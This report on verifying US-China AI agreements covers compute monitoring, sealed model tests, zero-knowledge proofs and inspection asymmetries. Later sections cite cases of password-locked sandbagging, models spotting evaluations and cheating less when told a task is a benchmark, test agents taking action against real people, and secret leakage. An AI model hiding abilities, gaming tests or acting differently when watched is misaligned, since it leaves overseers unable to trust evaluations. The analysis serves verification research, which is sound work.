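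Nvidia's H100 already has a version of confidential computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes it as better suited to checking a single chip than a frontier training run across thousands of chips, although Nvidia has indicated that a later generation will support larger groups.

Both governments would have to trust whoever designed and made the chips. Beijing would depend on attestations from American chips, and Washington on attestations from Huawei chips. The operator also keeps the chips in its own building, where it can attack them with laboratory equipment.

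Such features have failed before. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. In 2024 researchers found 55 flaws in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related features. Software updates usually can't fix hardware flaws, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. Inspectors could take apart a random sample of chips layer by layer and use an electron microscope to compare them with the design, but the chipmaker would first have to show them the design.

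### Separate devices and enclosures

The main reason to use separate devices, such as taps and power meters, is suspicion of features built into the chips. Both countries could use the same simple, published design, and each could dismantle a random sample to look for hidden functions. Engineers could replace a faulty meter without replacing the AI chip beside it. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes combining taps with a separate auditing system so that neither government needs to trust the other's chips. However, inspectors would have to infer what a chip is doing from measurements taken outside it. Precise checks might also require making and installing millions of devices, one for each chip.

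The devices need protection when inspectors are away. A tamper-evident enclosure shows whether someone has opened it, like the seals the IAEA uses. A tamper-proof enclosure has to keep intruders out or destroy its contents in time, which is much harder. Both kinds protect other evidence but provide none about the work done inside, and both sides would want to examine samples before relying on them.

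*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip and save snapshots of its memory. An enclosure could destroy the chip if it detected tampering. By a 2024 estimate, engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. A government would need to be very confident in the design, because a false alarm, whether accidental or triggered by a rival, could destroy its chips.

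### Proof that memory is empty

A verifier may also want to check that a group of chips isn't holding a secret model, for example before the chips start a declared job. The operator first removes its own data. The verifier then fills the chips' memory with random numbers and asks for them back. A computer can't compress random numbers, so if the chips return them all, they must have had room to store them, which they wouldn't have if a model were still taking up memory.

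Suppose 100 chips have 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 8 terabytes in total. If the verifier fills 95% of it, only 400 gigabytes remain, which is too little for a two-terabyte model. Filling the memory would take a little over a minute at 100 gigabytes a second.

The test reveals nothing about the operator's weights, because they are no longer in the memory being tested. But it covers only the memory that inspectors know about, and only at the time of the test. The operator could keep a copy of the weights on a disk, or pass the random numbers to another computer through a hidden cable. The verifier would therefore have to combine the test with taps and a physical search. Baker and colleagues say only that taps might be able to perform the test.

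### Power use and bandwidth

Every calculation uses energy, so a meter on the power cable should limit how much hidden work a chip can do. The meter doesn't reveal any weights, and both sides could inspect it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this limit on Nvidia's A100 chips and found it very loose.

The energy an operation uses depends on the numbers involved, their format and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Suppose it declares 100 operations. The verifier has to allow for 1.5 units of energy per operation, but the operator can do them for 1 unit each. That leaves 50 units. If a hidden operation costs 0.5 units, the operator can do

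(1.5 − 1) × 100 / 0.5 = 100 hidden operations

without exceeding the expected total, as long as the chip has time for them.

In the worst case for the A100, a verifier using a meter couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's full capacity for declared work. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a less precise number format that runs twice as fast. An operator might not be able to reach this upper limit, but Kimpson and colleagues found a way to hide at least 41%. When the verifier could re-run the declared work under known conditions, the limit fell to 5.9% in the most restricted case.

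Even 5.9% is a lot of computation at the largest sites. If the same figure applied to Colossus 2, and the hidden operations were useful for training, they would total 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks. Power meters could still expose crude cheating or make recomputation harder to evade.

Limiting the bandwidth out of a group of chips is simpler. Chips that train a large model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer questions mostly send text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. Engineers could probably do this with minor changes to existing equipment, and the verifier wouldn't need to see any code. Both sides would need to be able to inspect the device that slows the link.

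If each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second and each token takes 4 bytes, the group of 128 chips needs a link of about one megabyte a second. Sending out a two-terabyte model, or one full update to its weights, would take 23 days at that speed. On their own, the 128 chips would need about seven and a half months to perform 10²⁴ operations and more than 60 years to perform 10²⁶.

The bandwidth limit protects weights less well with the data formats companies use. Cankaya and colleagues note that streaming services add about 200 bytes to every token. A link fast enough to carry that extra data could also transmit the same model's weights in about 11 hours, so operators would have to strip the extra data first. Developers may also find ways to train across slow links by exchanging less data.

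### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues arrange these methods, along with others that rely on people, into six layers:

1. Security features in the AI chips
2. Network taps
3. Power meters and other sensors, combined with recomputation
4. Whistleblower programmes
5. Interviews with staff
6. National intelligence

They think that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance largely independently of the others. The last three need the least preparation. For example, all relevant employees could regularly visit an office the verifier controls, each for the same length of time, so that a whistleblower wouldn't stand out. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 contributors to Gemini, but a secret project could involve far fewer people, especially as AI takes over more of the engineering.

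Several mediocre layers could add up to a good system. If a breach had a 40% chance of being caught by each of six independent layers, the overall chance would be

1 − 0.6⁶ ≈ 95%

This is about the level that the earlier example required when a successful breach was worth 100 and the penalty for getting caught was 5. But a small, loyal team could defeat whistleblower programmes, interviews and spies all at once. If those three layers succeed or fail together, they count as one, and the overall chance of detection falls to 87%.

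The technical layers can't yet do their part of the verification. Baker and colleagues expect a state could get around them until researchers make substantial progress. Funding for that research has been tiny compared with the cost of replacing insecure chips. One programme for secure devices beside AI chips received $4.1 million in grants in 2024, and funders announced a further $2 million to $10 million for related hardware in 2025.

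### The first pilots

Two companies have begun building parts of these systems. Amodo is building a pilot recomputation system by putting network taps and DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, and is also working on memory wipes and power analysis. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification equipment. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. Neither project is known to have produced results yet.

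IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends more test sites of this kind, open to government, industry and nonprofits. They would belong to a consortium led jointly by industry and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI.

American tests alone are unlikely to satisfy China, whose engineers would want to attack the equipment themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with the 1974 treaty limiting underground nuclear tests. In 1988 each let the other's scientists bring instruments to its test site and measure an explosion. Two years later they agreed on new verification rules, and the treaty came into force. The United States and China could test equipment together in a similar way, using a small AI cluster and an open-weight model so that a failure wouldn't expose secret weights.

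These checks apply only to chips that the inspectors know about. A state that wanted to cheat would do so where it was least likely to be caught. If audits would catch 95% of breaches at declared data centres but intelligence agencies would find only half of all hidden data centres, the state would build a hidden one and face a 50% chance of detection.

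## Testing a model's abilities without handing it over

An agreement could limit what AI models can do instead of how much computing goes into them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of a rule that states may widely deploy a powerful model only after someone has evaluated its risks and found them manageable. To check that rule, a government would have to test a model that its rival refuses to hand over. Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem, because they need to confirm that an object is a warhead without learning how to build one.

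### Recognising a warhead without seeing its design

Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors had to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25. The two had identical first stages, as Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* recounts, but the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so inspectors measured the neutrons coming from the missile. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that trained experts could check these measurements against an objective standard, and that AI has no equivalent.

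It is harder to verify that a country is dismantling real warheads. A dishonest country could submit a dummy and keep the weapon, but radiation readings detailed enough to expose the dummy would also reveal a real warhead's design.

One solution is an information barrier, a sealed box containing a detector and a computer. The computer compares the full reading with a few agreed attributes and shows the inspector only a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such systems from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative, which was meant to let the agency monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons. The box would check that a container held plutonium, that its isotopes were suitable for weapons, and that its mass exceeded an agreed minimum. Engineers built prototypes, but the two countries never put the system into use.

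Both sides have to trust the box, but the host may fear that it stores the secret reading, and the inspector may fear that a hidden switch turns the light green. The attributes can also be sensitive because they have to describe real warheads, according to *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017).

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to verify a warhead without measuring the secret. A neutron beam passes through the object and hits a grid of detectors. The counts would normally form an image of the warhead, so the host preloads the detectors with the negative of that image. If every detector should finish at 1,000, the host preloads 700 where 300 neutrons would pass through a genuine warhead, and 100 where 900 would.

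1. The two sides choose a template, a warhead that the inspector has good reason to think is genuine, such as one picked at random from a deployed missile.
2. The host secretly preloads two sets of detectors with the template's negative.
3. The inspector decides at random which set goes behind the template and which goes behind the object being tested.
4. They fire the beam through both, and the inspector reads the totals.
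5. If every detector shows about 1,000, the inspector accepts the object.

An honest host reveals only that the objects match, because the totals are the same for any design. A dishonest host could load one set with the negative of a dummy, and the dummy would pass if the inspector put that set behind it. But half the time the inspector would put that set behind the template, and the totals would be wrong. After ten rounds, the host's chance of escaping detection is 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.1%. *ZKPs* (2020) describes the same test using film, which turns a flat grey if the objects match.

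The experiment in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) confirmed key parts of the method on harmless test objects. No treaty has used the method, and it works only if the template is genuine.

### A sealed test for an AI model

Matching is much easier for models than for warheads. Copies of a model are identical bit for bit, so inspectors can compare their hashes, whereas matching warheads involves firing neutrons at them. But a dangerous ability emits nothing that a detector could pick up, so the tester has to run the model and see what it does.

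*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies three difficulties: testing the right model, protecting both sides' secrets, and making the test effective. The following procedure deals with the first two.

1. The developer gives the tester a hash of the model's weights and software, which fixes the model without revealing it.
2. The tester gives the developer a hash of its secret questions and marking scheme, so that it can't change them later.
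3. Both bring their files into a sealed computing environment, which checks them against the hashes.
4. The model answers the questions, and a program that both sides have approved marks the answers.
5. Only the agreed result leaves, such as a score or a pass. Both sides then watch the memory being wiped.
6. Inspectors later confirm that the model in service has the same hash, through attestation or by re-running a sample of its answers.

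The tester's questions may need as much protection as the model's weights. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that tests for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons risks can expose national security information. A detailed question about weapons may show a rival what the tester's own experts know.

The sealed environment could be a chip with confidential computing, if such chips become secure enough to withstand a determined state. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* instead proposes an isolated facility with hardware from both sides, where the machines repeat the same work and compare results.

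A pass or fail result reveals one bit, and a score from 0 to 1,000 reveals about ten, far too few to disclose the weights. But repeated tests add up. A tester allowed to submit 5,000 one-question tests would learn exactly which of 5,000 tasks the model could do. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) similarly notes that in commercial services, the model's outputs can reveal more than intended even when hardware keeps a user's data private. The agreement would therefore have to limit both the number of tests and what each one reports.

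A matching hash also gives only limited assurance. Any retraining changes the hash, so a developer that updates its model every few weeks would need to have it retested each time. And a model can gain abilities without any change to its weights if the developer gives it better tools or more time to reason. The test would have to allow for both, and inspectors would have to check that the developer didn't give the model better tools or more time than the test covered.

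### Remote queries and neutral sites

The tester could send questions over the internet, as a customer would. The weights would stay with the developer, but the developer would see the questions and could send them to a different model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that commercial providers can already serve a smaller model than the one they advertise without customers easily noticing. The tester would also receive full answers, which it could use to distill the model. Remote queries make the most sense for models that the developer already sells to the public.

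Testing at a neutral site would stop the developer from swapping models or reading the questions. But the site would hold both countries' weights and their most sensitive tests, making it an extremely valuable target for spies.

Even a friendly government can have trouble running such tests safely. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute could resume most of its testing about two months later. AISI's problem was containing the agents. A neutral site would also have to protect the weights from a rival.

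Two rival states have rarely relied on a third party to check compliance. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, found that in 58 of 61 bilateral arms control cases the parties inspected each other themselves.

### What zero-knowledge proofs now cost

Zero-knowledge proofs could reduce the need to trust the sealed environment. In *NanoZK* (2026), the developer proves each layer's computation separately, so many machines can share the work. The verifier then checks the proofs against a public fingerprint of the announced model's weights.

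Producing a proof still takes far longer than checking it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that the zkLLM system took 388 seconds to prove one inference by a model with 7 billion weights, and 2.4 seconds to verify it. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) gives a time of 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights processing 512 tokens. Both are far faster than the system mentioned earlier, which needed about 44 minutes per token.

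Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the model writes 10,000 tokens for each. At the *zkLLMPoT* speed, proving all ten million tokens would take

10⁷ / 512 × 131 ≈ 2.6 × 10⁶ seconds, or about a month

on one machine. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, a model with a trillion weights would need about six years, or three weeks on 100 machines. Long answers would cost more than this suggests, because the work of comparing every token with every other grows with the square of the length. Still, a government could probably afford to prove the results of an occasional test, though not everything a model does in service.

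*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a faster method that checks a random sample of the model's internal calculations. The verifier needs only 12 milliseconds, but each proof includes some of the model's weights, so frequent checks would gradually reveal the model.

Proofs are limited in scope as well as speed, because each covers only a precisely specified calculation. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) examines what happens when a check depends on outside judgements or measurements. A developer could prove that its model wrote a certain chemical recipe, but someone would still need to find out whether the recipe worked.

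### An AI inspector

The two sides could also agree on an AI system to do the inspecting. They would put a copy in the sealed environment and let it read material that no foreign inspector could see, such as the training code and the researchers' notes. It would answer an agreed question, for example whether the developer had trained the model to do badly on the test. They would then erase the copy so that, unlike a human inspector, it kept no memory of what it had read.

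*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that an AI inspector could check complex properties without leaking secrets, but only if AI develops favourably. Each side would worry that the other had planted hidden behaviour in the inspector. They could choose an open-weight model that both had examined, but a model's weights are far harder to check for sabotage than a camera. A false alarm would also be hard to resolve, since nobody could look at the evidence behind it.

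An AI inspector may also leak secrets by accident. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) tested models by giving them a secret word, telling them not to reveal it, and having them write stories. A guesser then chose which of two words was the secret, so random guesses would be right 50% of the time. The guesser was right for 79% of Llama 4's stories, 78% of Claude Opus 4.6's, and 42% of GPT-5.4's. When GPT-5.4 was told to avoid anything associated with the word, the figure fell to 9%. That is also a leak, because anyone who reversed the guesses would be right 91% of the time.

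Limiting an AI inspector to yes-or-no answers would greatly reduce how much confidential information it could leak, but the two sides would still need it to behave predictably. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) tested how ten models shared confidential information. Seven disclosed more when given technical evidence that their environment was secure than when simply told it was, and three disclosed less.

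### Measuring what a check gives away

Before agreeing to a check, an inspected state will want to know how much information the check would leak. Daley reports that recent work on minimal disclosure has measured and reduced leakage in six bounded verification tasks, but not across a whole inspection system.

A rival can combine harmless-looking results to learn more than any one of them reveals. Daley notes that a series of compliance reports may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. By combining the reports with satellite images, hiring records and data on power use, the rival might work out when the next model is due. It can also store the reports and analyse them later with better AI. Daley wants the parties to test whether results leak information when queries are repeated or when the results are combined with other data, and to limit how long anyone keeps them. Some leakage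 will remain, so each government will have to decide how much it can accept.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A sealed test shows only how a finished model answers certain questions. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan are outside experts who could see much more because they would have access similar to an employee's. They would examine how models are trained, report incidents, and check whether companies keep their safety commitments. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

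In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that Anthropic has since begun working with the evaluators it promised to admit, and he proposes making the practice part of American law. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the evaluators will come from several organisations and have access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. They will monitor, among other things, how much AI research is done by AI and how the company divides its computing power.

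This could make a company's promises more believable to Americans, but it wouldn't by itself reassure China. Beijing would have to trust evaluators who answer to American law and might face pressure to keep quiet. The evaluators would also see only the companies that admitted them, so they couldn't rule out a military project elsewhere. Washington would have the same doubts about Chinese evaluators in a Chinese laboratory. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the two countries would check each other's domestic enforcement.

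Giving the rival's evaluators the same access would answer these doubts, but it would expose nearly everything a sealed test is designed to protect. A more limited option is for domestic evaluators to hash their records as they work. If the two countries later reached an agreement, foreign inspectors could check a sample and know that nobody had rewritten it.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

The parties would also have to agree on what to measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests that AI developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first and largest stage of training. For each token, take the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of −ln p, and

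perplexity = e^loss

Lower loss and perplexity mean better predictions. If a model gives every correct token a probability of 50%, its loss is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test and GPT-4 had about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki proposes that companies agree on limits and cross each one only after their ability to monitor AI reaches a certain milestone.

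For arms control, a limit based on a model's loss has an advantage over a cap on training compute. More efficient training wouldn't weaken it, because a model with a given loss would be treated the same however little compute it took to train. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who considers perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

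Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which gives the company's own figures and some objections. The main objection is that the measure, loss, doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for completing tasks. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of abilities. A limit on loss alone could lead companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

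Each company also measures its loss on its own private code, so their figures aren't comparable. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for agreed limits on 30 November. But The Rupture Brief found no mention of an outside verifier in their essay. Two rival states would need to measure loss on the same text, perhaps in a sealed environment. They would also have to check that the submitted weights were the ones the developer built its final model from, since a developer trying to stay under a limit could submit a worse set.

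### Why a low score proves little

A high score shows that a model has an ability, but a low score may only mean that the tester prompted it badly or didn't give it the right tools. This is a serious problem for any limit on abilities, because proving compliance means showing that a model lacks the prohibited ability.

A model that succeeds at a forbidden task 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 300 attempts in a row. Failing all 300 attempts in a test therefore suggests that the success rate is below 1%. But a state could run the model 100,000 times, and a success rate of 0.1% would then give it about 100 successes.

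A developer could also train a model to fail unless the user enters a password. The tester might uncover this by briefly retraining the model inside the sealed environment, which can bring out hidden abilities. That would make the score more informative, though it wouldn't prove that nothing else was hidden.

The model itself may behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

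A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does, and there is some evidence that it does. In 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's own audit, the model's internal state suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and letting this shape a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company didn't show how far, or in which direction, the model's behaviour shifted.

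In a small experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. The model cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The author calls the results very tentative, and the experiment tested honesty on one task, not whether a model would hide a dangerous ability. However, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes.

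A sealed environment with no internet connection would probably look like a test to a capable model. Testers could make the test less obvious by replaying real requests from the model's ordinary work, but few of those would involve the dangerous tasks the other government most wanted to know about.

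## Whether the United States and China could be inspected on equal terms

The US government tests many leading Chinese AI models without asking permission, because their developers publish the weights. Chinese testers can't do the same with the strongest American models, whose weights are secret. Identical inspection rules would therefore reveal different things about each country and put different secrets at risk.

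### Open Chinese models and closed American ones

In July 2026 the five most heavily used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hundreds of AI systems, were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). One of the five developers was Z.ai, formerly Zhipu. CAISI, the American testing centre, finished assessing Z.ai's GLM-5.2 just 22 days after its release in June. CAISI (2026) found that it matched an American model from six months earlier in overall ability and one from four months earlier in hacking. CAISI had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind.

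*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The testers had it attack a simulated corporate network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5.

For this comparison, the testers used American models with their safeguards switched off. The Chinese government has no such access, even to one of the American models that worries it most. Baptista and Chen report that Anthropic offers Mythos, its model for cybersecurity work, only to organisations it has vetted. Chinese authorities worry that Mythos could find flaws in Chinese software and that Washington might use it against them, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

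Estimates of the AI gap between the United States and China depend on the measure. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at about 3% in performance. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measures the lag of Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 in months, and Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warns of a gap of up to nine months. These figures are compatible because a small difference in average scores can hide a large one on hard tasks. For example, Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on a test of building cyberattacks, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5.

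### What open weights leave out

Published weights reveal nothing about models that a company hasn't released. In August Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because the model was so good at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The model already existed during those weeks, but foreign testers couldn't download it. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai also keep the weights of some models private.

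China could also become less open. The Straits Times reports that commerce officials have discussed restricting foreign access to the country's best models, including unreleased ones. Chinese legal experts have suggested barring the most sensitive models from public release. An agreement that relied on Chinese companies publishing their weights could suddenly lose much of its evidence.

An inspector can also learn little from the weights about how a developer trained the model. Tripling the training text of the trillion-weight model in the earlier example would raise its training compute from 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 3.6 × 10²⁶ operations without making the finished model larger. An inspector enforcing a cap of 2 × 10²⁶ operations would need the training records to know whether the developer had complied.

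Military use is even harder to detect, because an army can download a public model, retrain it on secret data and run it on a closed network. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) devotes an annex of its report on Chinese AI to Zhipu and the Chinese army's Cyberspace Force. Testing Zhipu's public models can show how well they hack, but not what the army does with them. The committee is openly hostile to Chinese AI, but it reasonably warns that ordinary evaluations may miss some of a model's behaviour, which applies equally to American models.

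### Differences in compute, companies and chips

Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much compute as China, and this gap would affect even random recomputation. Suppose inspectors re-run 300 segments of each country's training log, with each segment representing the same amount of computing. If both countries falsified the same number of segments, and these made up 1% of China's log, they would make up only 0.11% of the American log, which is nine times as long. The inspectors would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment in China but only a 28% chance in the United States. They would need about 2,700 American samples to have the same chance in both countries.

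Counting visits could have the opposite effect. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones. Suppose each country accepts 12 visits a year. Three American companies would receive four each, while 12 Chinese companies would receive one each. If each visit has an independent 50% chance of exposing a breach, inspectors would catch a cheating American company 94% of the time and a cheating Chinese one 50%. Equal numbers could therefore favour either country, depending on what the treaty counts.

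Many of the AI chips in both countries are American designs. If inspectors relied on the chips' built-in security features, American engineers would understand the equipment much better than Chinese engineers would, and the H20 dispute showed how quickly Beijing suspects a backdoor. This imbalance may change. Chan (2026) told Congress in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that China is trying to build its own version of everything from chips to computing infrastructure.

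The chip shortage also affects where Chinese models run. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that publishing weights lets Chinese developers benefit from other companies' computers. An inspector who saw every data centre in China would still miss any use of those models on American servers.

### What journalists and employees can reveal

China learns a lot about American AI from public sources. American companies file building permits and financial reports, journalists investigate them, and their employees have publicly called for tools to slow development. In 2025 Reporters Without Borders ranked the United States 57th of 180 countries for press freedom and China 178th.

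The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection among the ways to verify what developers say about their systems. The same legal protections could work very differently in the United States and China. Chinese officials have discussed making leaks of proprietary AI technology a national security offence, a source told Reuters. Americans who disclose classified information can also go to prison, so whistleblowers would be least useful for checking secret military projects in either country. But the United States would probably get fewer warnings from Chinese employees than China would get from American ones.

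The United States can currently examine more of China's models than China can of America's, but China can read more about American companies than the United States can about Chinese ones. It's hard to say which country has the better view overall.

### Who gains from a warning

Daley examines a limited agreement in which each country must declare any training run above an agreed size before it starts. Both could keep developing AI, but each would get some warning of the other's advances. He thinks this could appeal to both if neither expects a small lead to last. If a lead could become permanent, the country that is behind would still welcome warning, but the leader would have little reason to give it.

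An invented example shows the difference. Suppose the United States has a 30% chance of making the next surprise breakthrough and China has a 10% chance. Advance notice of the other's breakthrough is worth 20, because it avoids an expensive emergency effort to catch up. Giving notice of one's own costs k, the value of surprise. The two countries can then expect to gain

United States: 0.1 × 20 − 0.3k = 2 − 0.3k

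China: 0.3 × 20 − 0.1k = 6 − 0.1k

If a lead fades quickly and k is 5, the United States gains 0.5 and China gains 5.5. If k is 10, the United States loses 1 and China still gains 5. China could then make the deal worthwhile for the United States by offering a concession, such as declaring smaller runs than the United States has to. If k is above 20, the United States loses more than China gains, and no concession would be enough. Unequal terms can therefore make a deal possible, but only if surprise isn't worth too much.

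### Chinese arguments for verification

Some Chinese scholars want verification and object mainly to who designs it. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) of Tsinghua University complains that American institutions write the safety standards for American companies' products, and that access to the best models depends more on geopolitical alignment than on safety records. Dong also agrees with Washington that a safety pledge offers little reassurance unless outsiders can check it.

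Dong thinks the United States and China should cooperate before they trust each other, because Cold War inspections were useful precisely when trust was scarce. Dong proposes testing models for dangerous abilities before release, keeping records that developers can't secretly alter, and using cryptography to prove what happened without revealing weights. These checks would have to be "continuous, independent and jointly designed". Dong admits that the two countries would still argue about where to draw red lines and where test data should come from.

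The two countries already have some common ground on tests. Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5 using ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University that CAISI also uses. But some Chinese writers are suspicious of American testing in which China has no part. An American think tank proposed in a report that the US government assess the security risks of major Chinese models within 72 hours of release. An introduction to the report's Chinese translation, which the Chinese site Huxiu republished, dismissed the security threats it described as arguments for suppressing China.

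*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, is the most substantial joint work so far. Its twelve authors, who include Song Yuxin, Lu Chuanying, Zhang Xueyu and Wang Dong from China, want to turn broad goals into claims that someone can check. For example, "Our AI is safe" is too vague, but an inspector could check the claim that no training run at a certain site exceeded 10²⁶ operations in March.

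Shih and colleagues discuss three approaches to verification that could complement one another: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Natural examples are outside evaluators, cryptographic proofs and monitored data centres. The differences between the United States and China would affect each approach in its own way. Evaluators need freedom to report what they find, and data centre monitoring needs hardware that both countries trust, while a mathematical proof depends less on who checks it.

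Agreement among scholars doesn't commit either government. Dong doesn't say Chinese laboratories should admit American inspectors, and Shih and colleagues say acceptable arrangements still need research, testing, and talks with officials and companies.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Better monitoring could worsen the loop Daley describes, in which fear of spying and demands for proof feed each other. Suppose new software raises an inspector's chance of finding a forbidden run in a laboratory's reports from 70% to 85%, but also exposes more of the laboratory's secrets. The laboratory could respond by reporting less, which might bring detection back to 70%. Opponents of the agreement, knowing that 85% was possible, would now call 70% unacceptable. The inspected country would have to reveal more than before to satisfy them, and would have more reason to fear doing so.

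Daley's remedy is to separate evidence of compliance from other secrets, which he calls filterability. The inspected country should be able to confirm what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on a promise that they will ignore secrets. The network taps that send out only hashes come close to this. But filterability can't limit what a rival learns by combining the reports with its own intelligence.

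Even if a verification system leaked nothing, governments would still have to decide how much certainty is enough. Daley draws on the political scientist Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which shows that whether verification is adequate is a political judgement. Engineers can estimate that a system has an 80% chance of detecting a hidden run of 10²⁵ operations within a month, but a government has to decide whether to accept a 20% chance of missing it. The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same kind of choice in 1963, when they disagreed over whether to allow three inspections or seven.

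Engineering can still narrow the argument. Daley wants experts to test ways of cheating against threats that both sides have agreed on beforehand, disclose who paid for the work, and have others repeat it. This would make it harder for opponents to cite every imaginable trick as a reason to reject the agreement. But a senator or general who opposes it for other reasons could still demand 99%.

### Ways to balance the terms

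The two governments could try to equalise their risks from inspection rather than the number of visits they accept. Suppose each visit has a 1% chance of leaking a developer's most valuable secrets, and that a leak would save Chinese developers eight months if it came from an American laboratory but save American developers only one month if it came from a Chinese laboratory. Ten visits to each country would then save Chinese developers an average of 0.8 months and American developers 0.1 months.

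Cutting visits to American sites to about an eighth would balance the risk, but China would learn too little. Making each of those visits an eighth as likely to leak would be better, for instance by letting only a pass or fail result leave a sealed room. China might still call this unequal and ask for credit for the weights its companies already publish. The United States would probably answer that those companies publish for commercial reasons and could stop.

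A joint secretariat could keep most of the data away from both governments. In Daley's version, laws in each country would require laboratories, cloud companies and other operators of large clusters to keep records that they couldn't secretly alter. The secretariat would receive narrow reports, compare them with lists of chips, and ask for a visit if they didn't match. The two countries would agree in advance on what counted as a serious breach and what would follow.

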